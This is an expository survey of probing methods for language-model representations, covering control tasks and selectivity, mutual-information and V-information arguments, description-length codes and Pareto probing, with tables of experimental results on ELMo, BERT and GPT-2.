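Hewitt and Liang ran the experiment on ELMo's first layer with the Penn Treebank. For tagging they compared linear and MLP probes. For dependency edges they used a bilinear probe in place of the linear one, because the input is a pair of words. It scores word *j* as the head of word *i* by computing *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ, with one trained matrix *A*, and a softmax over all the words in the sentence turns the scores into probabilities. With the default settings, the results were as follows:

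| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(In their text, Hewitt and Liang give the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in their table that number belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

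The MLP and linear probes have nearly the same tagging accuracy, but the control task shows that the MLP is better at memorising random labels. It gets 92.8% of held-out words right on that task. The linear probe also memorises, but less, and gets 71.2%. On real tags, the MLP's advantage is a tenth of a point, or about 40 of the 40,117 words in the evaluation set, so extra memorising could easily account for it.

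Low selectivity shows that the MLP probe could have memorised much of what it needed, but not that it did so. On dependency edges, ELMo's training must have contributed something to the MLP's 92.3%, even though selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang ran the same kind of probe on Proj0, the untrained network that starts from ELMo's context-free word vectors. Memorising was easier there, since the probe scored 95.5% on the control task, compared with 93.5% on ELMo in the same set of runs. Yet it reached only 86.5% on dependency edges, six points lower than on ELMo.

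Selectivity also can't be compared between tagging and dependency edges. The control task for edges has only three behaviours to memorise, so it may be easier than the control task for tagging, which has 45 labels.

### Limiting the probe

Hewitt and Liang tested which existing methods of restraining a probe raised selectivity without greatly reducing accuracy. Researchers can make the hidden layer smaller or, in a linear probe, limit the rank of the matrix. They can also train on fewer sentences, stop training early, or use weight decay, which penalises large weights. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step so that the probe cannot depend on any one of them.

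The table shows accuracy, with selectivity in brackets, for the default probes, for probes with 40% dropout, and for probes with a limit that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand with the help of the control tasks:

| Task and probe | Default | 40% dropout | Hand-picked limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.1 (29.8) | 97.0 (33.0), rank 10 |
| Tagging, MLP | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.5 (4.1) | 97.2 (16.6), 10 hidden values |
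| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 (6.6) | 90.4 (16.7) | 91.0 (7.9), weight decay 0.01 |
| Edges, MLP | 92.3 (−0.7) | 93.8 (0.7) | 90.5 (6.2), weight decay 0.1 |

Cutting the MLP tagging probe's hidden layer from 1,000 values to 10 almost quadrupled its selectivity and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probes in common use were much larger than necessary. Weight decay also worked, but only at certain strengths, which researchers have to find by trial.

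Dropout mostly failed to make MLP probes more selective, and for tagging it slightly lowered their selectivity. This is probably because dropout is meant to help a model generalise to new data. Generalising also helps on the control task, because a word keeps its random label in new sentences. Dropout made the bilinear probe considerably more selective. Early stopping had little effect on selectivity for tagging but made the MLP probes for dependency edges more selective.

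Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 raised selectivity for tagging. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that the probe needs fewer examples to learn real tags than random ones, but that is only part of the explanation. With 400 training sentences, the probe has never seen many of the test words and can only guess their control labels, so control accuracy would fall even if the probe memorised every label it saw. For dependency edges, the smaller training sets also considerably reduced accuracy on the linguistic task.

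The number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to how much it can memorise. An MLP probe with 10 hidden values has fewer than 11,000 weights, compared with about 46,000 in the linear probe, but it scored higher on the control task (80.6% against 71.2%). This is a good reason to measure the capacity to memorise directly, as control tasks do.

### Which layer of ELMo knows more about parts of speech?

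Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggested instead that words may be easier to identify from the first layer's vectors because it is closer to the input, and that a probe can use a word's identity to predict its tag. They compared the two layers with Proj0. The control accuracies below are tagging accuracy minus selectivity.

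| Representation | Linear: tagging | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: tagging | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 2 is 0.6 points less accurate than layer 1 but 5.4 points more selective. The whole gain in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy falls by 6.0 points. The comparison therefore shows that word identity is harder to extract from layer 2 and that tagging accuracy hardly suffers, not that layer 2 is better for tagging. Hewitt says in his blog post that this result "merely reopens the question" and does not confirm his explanation.

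An MLP probe tags slightly better from the untrained network, Proj0, than from ELMo's second layer, but probes can also memorise far more from Proj0, so the second layer may still add something. Because layer 2 gives a probe less access to word identity, Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe's accuracy there must come from something ELMo learned. This is plausible, but "must" is too strong, since an MLP probe still gets 88.2% of the random labels right on layer 2. Settling the question would require measuring what the layer adds once the probe is given the word, as Hewitt's later method, conditional probing, does.

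The pattern is less clear for dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective with every probe on both tasks, but their table shows that the bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the tagging experiment with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers. Accuracy did not reliably rank the layers of the probed model, because their order changed with the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%, and with another the scores were 97.38% and 97.48%.

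Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to send all the tags to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise many separate facts takes many bits to describe, even if it is just as accurate. On layer 1, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the control labels 470. On layer 2, they took 103 and 612. They also used a training method that removes unnecessary parts of the probe. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 values in the two hidden layers for real tags, but 272 and 260 for control labels.

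Layer 1 is better for tagging by description length, but layer 2 is better by selectivity. Description length measures how easily a probe can get the tags from a layer by any means, including word identity, while selectivity is higher when word identity is hard to extract.

### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probing needs controls but rejected control tasks on three grounds. They also argued from information theory that the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is a false dichotomy, because the best probe gives the best estimate of the information in a representation.

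They objected that control tasks remove ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a tagger needs the context to decide. In the control task, "love" has one label everywhere. With ELMo's context-free word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe got 96.3% of the control labels right but only 93.7% of the real tags, because the vector for "love" is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb. One therefore cannot treat control accuracy as the memorised part of the linguistic score and selectivity as the part that ELMo contributed. But Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how well a probe can memorise a decision for each word type, which requires labels that depend only on the word type. The objection is a much stronger argument against treating selectivity as an absolute quantity than against using it to compare two probes on the same representation.

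Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that a lookup table, with no trained weights, solves the control task as well as anything can. It stores the label of every word in the training set and guesses the most common label for all other words. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test words that are new) × (share of those words that do not have the most common label)

Suppose a test set has 10,000 words, of which 300 are new, and the most common label applies to 15% of the new words. The table labels all 9,700 known words and 45 of the new ones correctly, so its accuracy is 97.45%.

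Pimentel and colleagues saw this as a sign that the task is trivial and unlike natural language. But Hewitt and Liang had themselves stated nearly the same upper limit, and a pure memoriser should be the best solution to a task that tests memorising. A real difficulty is that a probe receives vectors instead of the words a lookup table receives, so it has to recover the word first. How well it can do so depends on the representation.

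Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared a linear probe and an MLP probe with a method that needs no separate classifier. This method trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

| Method | Tagging, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Tagging, random GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
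|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the weights were random, so it doesn't depend on the probe alone. The two kinds of control also give opposite results for the prefix. It is the worst of the three by selectivity because it memorises best, but the most trustworthy on the random network because it learns almost nothing there. For comparison, always choosing the most common tag would score 12.6%.

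Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task is therefore correct only for the link between word and label, because the word's identity has to come from the representation. Their layer comparison depends on this, since it treats a change in control accuracy as a change in how accessible the word's identity is. Researchers can use selectivity to compare probes on one representation, or representations under one probe. If both change at once, they cannot tell which caused the difference. This happens with the prefix, which alters GPT-2's own computation.

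The third objection of Pimentel and colleagues was that memorising is part of knowing a language. Children have to learn words one at a time, so they saw no reason for a method that measures linguistic knowledge to penalise memory. Hewitt and Liang could answer that it matters where the knowledge is stored. If ELMo's training has placed nouns close together, a probe can learn the region from some nouns and correctly tag others. If it has not, the probe has to learn from the treebank that "dog" is a noun, that "cat" is a noun, and so on, and it stores these facts in its own weights. The objection does apply to anyone who maximises selectivity alone, since a probe that cannot recall anything about individual words may miss knowledge that the network has. Hewitt and Liang also asked for high accuracy, and accepted that an MLP might be the better choice for dependency edges, where it was more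 accurate.

The two groups also disagreed about a small study of errors. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear and ten MLP probes for tagging and compared their mistakes by hand. The MLP probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP probes were combining separate signals for names and plural endings into a distinction that ELMo does not make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead. They were treating every wrong tag as a misreading of ELMo, whereas Hewitt and Liang were worried about a probe that arrives at tags, right or wrong, using a distinction that ELMo does not make. The error study cannot settle the disagreement because it does not show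 which signals either kind of probe used.

### Alternatives and later uses

Pimentel and colleagues suggested keeping the real labels and degrading the representation instead of randomizing the labels, for example by replacing each vector with a context-free one for the same word. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two approaches are nearly equivalent if both are measured by the probe's loss. Belinkov accepts this in his review, but the experimental support is thin. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz considered this high because it was comparable to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low could equally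 mean that all these rankings of probes are noisy.

Some of the critics later moved closer to Hewitt and Liang. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) conceded that choosing probes only for accuracy reveals nothing about the representation, but showed that choosing only for simplicity is no better. The simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which contain only the word's identity, so by that standard one-hot vectors would almost always encode more grammar than BERT. They instead plotted accuracy against complexity for a range of probes and compared representations by the resulting curves. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise its training data when the labels are shuffled, which resembles a control task. They also concluded that part-of-speech tagging is too easy to separate good representations from simple ones, and recommended full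 dependency parsing.

Control tasks have nevertheless become a routine check. For example, the 2023 study *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* includes one with 17 random tags to make sure its probe is not too expressive. As Belinkov notes, the original design suits properties of words, but how to extend it to properties of whole sentences is less clear. To adapt it, researchers first have to decide what their probe might exploit instead of word identity.

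*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes rely on position. The probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position cannot help separate successes from failures. All 50 main probes beat this second control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. Its control probes stayed at the level that position alone would give, while nearly all the real probes scored close to 100%. This result rules out position as an explanation, but the shuffle is a weaker test of memory than the original control task, because the shuffled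 labels follow no rule that a probe could memorise and apply to new inputs.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in words, uses no control task. All its test words are absent from the training data, so a probe cannot have memorised their labels. This justifies leaving out a control task with random labels per word type, since any probe would score at chance on the labels of unseen words. But a probe could still learn to count letters for itself from a representation that preserves the spelling, although this is less likely because the study's probe is a single linear layer.

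## If the sentence already holds the information, what does a probe measure?

Control tasks assume a difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned to work the property out. Pimentel and colleagues criticised control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and argued that this difference disappears once we define exactly what a probe measures. Their argument has the odd consequence that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence. Other researchers, and later Pimentel himself, responded by looking for a different quantity to measure.

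### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Researchers often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about a property. Pimentel and colleagues took "how much information" in its technical sense, as mutual information. If *T* is a word's tag and *R* is its representation, the mutual information is

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*), the entropy of the tags, is the average number of bits needed to specify a word's tag to someone who knows only how common each tag is. H(*T* | *R*) is the average number still needed if that person also has the representation and can do unlimited computation on it. The difference is the average number of bits of information the representation gives about the tag.

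Nobody can calculate H(*T* | *R*) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each tag given each vector, but a probe can provide an estimate. For each word, the probe outputs a probability for every tag. Its loss on that word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct tag, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits. The average loss is the probe's cross-entropy, and

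cross-entropy = H(*T* | *R*) + KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore never lower than H(*T* | *R*), which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − cross-entropy

A better probe raises this bound but cannot raise it above the true value, apart from chance errors on a finite test set. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. On this view, a probe that "learns the task" only gives a closer estimate of the information already in the representation.

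Zhu and Rudzicz used the same equation to defend the distinction between the representation's contribution and the probe's. They wrote it as

cross-entropy = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL

A low loss can come from an informative representation, which makes I(*T*; *R*) large, or from a probe that fits well, which makes KL small. A low loss proves that the information is present, no matter how the probe achieved it. But if one representation gives a lower loss than another, the difference may come from either term, and nobody can measure KL separately.

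### Why BERT cannot add information

The surprising part of the argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. It states that applying a function *f* to some data *X* cannot increase the information about *T*:

I(*T*; *f*(*X*)) ≤ I(*T*; *X*)

The reason is simple if computation is free. Anyone who has *X* can compute *f*(*X*), and can therefore make every prediction that *f*(*X*) allows.

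Pimentel and colleagues added one assumption, that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. The proof then takes three steps. In it, *S* is the sentence and BERT(*S*) is the series of vectors BERT computes from it.

1. BERT's output is a function of the sentence, so I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≤ I(*T*; *S*).
2. Different sentences have different outputs, so there is a function that maps each output back to its sentence. It could be an enormous lookup table. The sentence is therefore also a function of BERT's output, and I(*T*; *S*) ≤ I(*T*; BERT(*S*)).
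3. Each quantity is at most as large as the other, so they are equal.

If probing estimates mutual information, we know the result before running the experiment. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and called the search for syntax in contextual embeddings "nonsensical" under their definition.

They considered the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, which makes an exact coincidence extremely unlikely. (They ignored that computers store numbers with limited precision.) Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) gave stronger support for a related family of models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they proved that transformers that read from left to right almost surely give different texts different vectors at the last word. Exceptions require special circumstances, such as two vocabulary items with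 identical starting vectors or deliberate rounding of the numbers. They also found no matching vectors in billions of comparisons on six language models. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the vectors at one layer. It tries candidate words at the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, then does the same at the next position. The inverse function in step 2 can therefore be computed for these models, but this method runs the language model repeatedly, which no ordinary probe does.

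Their theorem holds for networks with random weights as well as trained ones. An untrained network that gives every sentence a distinct representation already has all the information about syntax that any network could have, so mutual information cannot show what such a network gains from training.

### BERT against fastText

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and proposed what they called a control function. This is a function *c* that removes something from the representation, so that one can measure how much information about the property goes with it. Their main example first recovers the word type from BERT's vector, which is possible in principle if all the vectors are distinct. It then looks up that word's vector in fastText, a method that gives each word type one fixed vector. What remains is a representation without context. They defined the gain as

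gain = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

English tagging used 16 tags. Their entropy would be 4 bits if all were equally common, but some are more frequent than others, so it is 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe on fastText's vectors left 0.39 bits. The estimated gain from context is therefore 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy.

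To get these estimates, they trained 50 MLP probes of different sizes for each representation and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. They used multilingual BERT and 11 languages. Besides tagging, they tested dependency labelling, in which the probe receives the vectors of two linked words and predicts the grammatical relation between them. The table gives the results in bits, with gains calculated before rounding.

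| Language | Tagging: left given BERT | Tagging: left given fastText | Tagging: gain | Dependency labels: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
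| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

BERT did better than fastText on tagging in only five of the 11 languages. It did better on dependency labels in all 11, but by at most about 12% (in English). Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

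The percentages, including the 12%, are small partly because they are shares of the total label entropy, most of which even fastText removes. In English, BERT removes about 40% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves for tagging (0.16 of 0.39 bits) and 55% for dependency labels (0.55 of 1.00). The comparison also put BERT at a disadvantage, since a single model had to cover all the languages while fastText had separate vectors for each.

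Negative gains should be impossible. The fastText vector is a function of BERT's vector, so it cannot contain more information. But the experiment measures the losses of two probes, and each loss includes that probe's own error:

estimated gain = true gain + KL(fastText probe) − KL(BERT probe)

The estimated gain is negative when the BERT probe falls short of the ideal by more than the other probe does, and the difference is larger than the true gain. In Turkish, the BERT probe must have been at least 0.13 bits further from the true probabilities than the fastText probe, apart from sampling error. With limited training data, a probe may fail to extract all the information in BERT's vectors. But treebank size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the estimated gain is negative for Finnish, with about 163,000 training words, and positive for Marathi, with about 3,000.

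The same equation applies to the positive gains. Each probe gives a lower bound on the information in its own representation, but subtracting one bound from the other does not give a lower bound on the difference in information, so the 0.16-bit gain for English could be too high or too low.

Better probes would solve this problem, but perfect ones would measure a property of English and reveal nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that with perfect probes, the gain equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds about a word's tag when the word itself is known. That quantity depends on how ambiguous English words are and how well their context resolves the ambiguity, so it would be the same for any network that keeps sentences distinct.

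They acknowledged another way to understand probing, in which BERT makes syntactic information easier to extract. Counting a probe's layers would not measure that ease, since an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. They left it to others to define ease of extraction.

### Information that a given probe can use

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues accepted the proof but rejected the premise that probing should estimate mutual information. They compared an encrypted document with its plain text. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. But a reader can easily tell the topic from the plain text and is unlikely ever to work it out from the encrypted version. Mutual information therefore doesn't measure how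 much decryption helps. Similarly, if each sentence had its own arbitrary number, those numbers would have as much mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's vectors, but would be much less useful.

The quantity that Hewitt and colleagues used instead comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It requires choosing a family V of functions that turn a representation into probabilities for the labels, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any function in the family can achieve:

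H_V(*T* | *R*) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[*R*](*T*)]

E stands for the average over all words, and "inf" (infimum) for the lowest value that the functions reach or approach. H_V(*T*) is the same quantity for functions that receive no representation. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(*R* → *T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T* | *R*)

The family V must include functions that ignore their input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

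The earlier example of a property that holds when exactly one of two numbers is 1 shows how V-information can grow when mutual information cannot. Suppose each number is 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. The property has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two numbers determine it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than give the property a probability of 1/2 every time, so the V-information is 0 if V is the family of linear probes. Suppose the next layer adds a third number, which is 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

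The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for V-information, which Xu and colleagues saw as an advantage. This fits how deep networks turn raw input into features that simple classifiers can use, and it agrees with Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes do better on the later layers of an image classifier.

Pimentel and colleagues treat a restricted probe as only giving a worse estimate of a quantity that does not depend on the probe. Hewitt and colleagues instead treat the family of probes as part of what is being measured, so choosing a family amounts to a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, for example, tests the hypothesis that the network stores syntax trees as squared distances under a linear transformation. A poor score counts against that hypothesis, but does not show that the network lacks syntax.

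V-information also allows a different reading of the negative results for BERT. A gain of −0.13 bits in Turkish must be an error if unlimited computation is allowed, but it can be a real difference if V is a particular family of MLPs. BERT's vectors may make Turkish tags less accessible to those MLPs than fastText's vectors do, because converting BERT's vectors into fastText's may require a function outside the family. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a lack of training data.

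A trained probe still only approximates the best function in its family, so estimates of V-information can also be too low, though the problem is smaller for simple families. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error, assuming the log-probabilities are bounded. For typical families, this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and it is lower for families that are less able to fit random noise. Their theory does not determine which family to choose. Hewitt and colleagues wrote that the reasons for the choice have to come from outside the theory, and they deliberately did not recommend a family.

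*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also examines how computation can create information, but it focuses on training data. It defines structure as the information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. This excludes anything that such a learner cannot distinguish from randomness, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

### Counting the cost of learning

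V-information depends on the best function in a family, regardless of how many examples a probe needs to find it. Two representations can have the same V-information even if a probe needs a hundred examples on one and a hundred thousand on the other. Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, which also accounts for how many examples the probe needs.

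They described it as a transmission from Alice to Bob. Both have the representations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, but only Alice has the labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. If they shared a trained probe, Alice could send each label in −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label. This number is the probe's loss on that word. A label with probability 0.99 would take about 0.015 bits, and one with probability 0.01 would take about 6.6. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message also has to convey what the probe has learned.

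The online code does this without sending the probe's weights.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the form of the probe, its random starting weights and the method of training. They also divide the data into blocks. Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total with each further block until they reached 100%.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without using a probe. With *K* possible labels, each costs log₂ *K* bits. For 45 tags this is about 5.5 bits.
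3. Both now have the labels of the first block, so each trains the agreed probe on them and gets the same result.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the labels of the second block. Labels that it predicts well are cheap to send.
5. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They continue until Bob has all the labels.

If *t*ᵢ is the position of the last word in block *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ words, the total length for *S* blocks is

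L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1 | representations of block *i* + 1)

where *i* runs from 1 to *S* − 1. Nobody has to send anything in practice, because the formula needs only the losses of the successive probes. If a probe can pick up the pattern from a few examples, most of the labels are cheap. If it needs many examples, Alice has to send large blocks at a high price.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a range of plausible values and uses fewer bits for weights that can be imprecise. To calculate the number of bits, Alice and Bob must agree in advance on a prior, a distribution over the weights' likely values. This code pruned the probes when Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control-task experiment.

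The table shows the results of that repeat with the online code, for an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 values each. Lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo representation | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random labels | Online code: real tags | Online code: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

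On the context-free vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the random labels take 1.7 times as many bits to send. On the two higher layers, the probe's accuracy on real tags and random labels differs by less than eight points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits. Each word type's random label takes many bits to send until the probe has memorised it.

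Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten sizes of probe. For the context-free vectors, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random labels, but the real tags always had the shorter code. Voita and Titov described accuracy as wrong in those eight cases. That criticism is unfair, since context-free vectors determine the random labels but not all the real tags. Description length shows how much the probe had to learn, which accuracy does not.

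Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the context-free vectors had random weights. On a larger tagging dataset, a probe on the first layer scored 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one. The online code took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one. They argued that accuracy hides such differences, but this depends on whether one compares accuracies or error rates. The random network's error rate, 4.3%, is almost twice the trained network's 2.2%, a larger ratio than between the code lengths.

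### What description length leaves open

The researcher still has to choose the probe's form, the training method and the block boundaries. Hewitt and colleagues observed that choosing the probe's form is much like choosing V. Voita and Titov found that their conclusions about tagging held for all ten probe sizes, but all ten probes were MLPs with one or two hidden layers. The variational code also depends on its prior. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues warned that one can always adjust the prior to favour certain probes, even if they are not intuitively simple.

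The size of the dataset can also change which of two representations looks better, even when the representations themselves stay the same. Suppose the probe uses 10 kilobits for learning and then 0.10 bits per word with representation A, and 40 kilobits and then 0.05 bits per word with representation B. For 100,000 words, the totals are 20 kilobits for A and 45 for B, so A looks better. For a million words, they are 110 and 90, so B looks better.

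*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) proposes surplus description length, which counts only the bits above a fixed target loss. On a plot of the probe's loss against the number of training examples, it is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the target. It stops growing with the dataset once the probe reaches the target. But the researcher has to choose the target, and if the probe never reaches it with the available data, the result is only a lower bound.

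*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) criticises the version that takes the best achievable loss as the target, because that loss is often unknown and the definition assumes an effectively unlimited supply of examples. The proposed replacement subtracts the trained model's actual loss on test data, so one can compute it for a dataset of any size.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, preferred to report the whole curve. They acknowledged that the 2020 argument applied only in the limit of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a pretrained network at all. Their Bayesian mutual information is the average loss of a learner that has seen *N* labelled examples when it predicts without the representation, minus its average loss when it predicts with the representation. It starts at zero and, unlike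 mutual information, can be negative.

Under some technical conditions, as *N* grows, it approaches mutual information if the learner's family of functions includes the true probabilities, and V-information otherwise. Those two quantities describe the limit of unlimited data, but most of the practical differences between representations appear with less data. With very few examples, the learner overfitted on BERT's large vectors and predicted worse than it would have using only the frequencies of the labels. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a more compact version of BERT, gave the best representation.

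### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy and complexity separately and plotted one against the other. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier, a curve that shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. A representation whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better however one weighs accuracy against complexity. If the curves cross, which representation is better depends on how much complexity one allows.

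The Pareto hypervolume summarises a curve as the area beneath it. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The probe with complexity 0.6 is excluded because the one with complexity 0.5 is both simpler and more accurate. The area is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. The calculation requires an upper limit on complexity, and Pimentel and colleagues advised against reporting the area without the curve.

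They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, which adds up how strongly the matrix stretches space in each independent direction. For MLP probes, they shuffled the labels among all the word tokens in the training data and measured how many the probe could memorise. Unlike a control task, shuffling gives different occurrences of the same word unrelated labels, so they had to measure accuracy on the training data. In another version, they also shuffled the words so the probe could not use the structure of real sentences to memorise the labels.

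When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, probes tagged words more accurately from fastText or one-hot vectors than from BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This result is less damaging to BERT than it looks, partly because Pimentel and colleagues trained the one-hot vectors, but no others, along with the probe, and neither the rank nor the nuclear norm counts the added weights. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by ten and dividing the probe's weights by ten leaves the predictions the same but makes the probe appear ten times simpler.

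Pimentel and colleagues blamed the task instead. A dictionary that stores tags from the training data gets 86% of English tags right, so context can add little. They therefore turned to full dependency parsing, using a standard parser without the component that combines information across words. When they measured complexity with shuffled labels, the English hypervolumes were 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, where it had done worst on tagging. In Marathi it was slightly behind fastText, at 0.25 against 0.27.

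The dictionary result is a good reason to distrust tagging as a test of context. But Pimentel and colleagues also rejected tagging because they found its result counter-intuitive, and they preferred parsing because it showed the advantage they expected. Someone who doubted that BERT encodes much syntax would not accept those expectations as a reason. The parsing scores are still evidence against that doubt, since simple probes could extract more of the tree from BERT in most of the languages tested.

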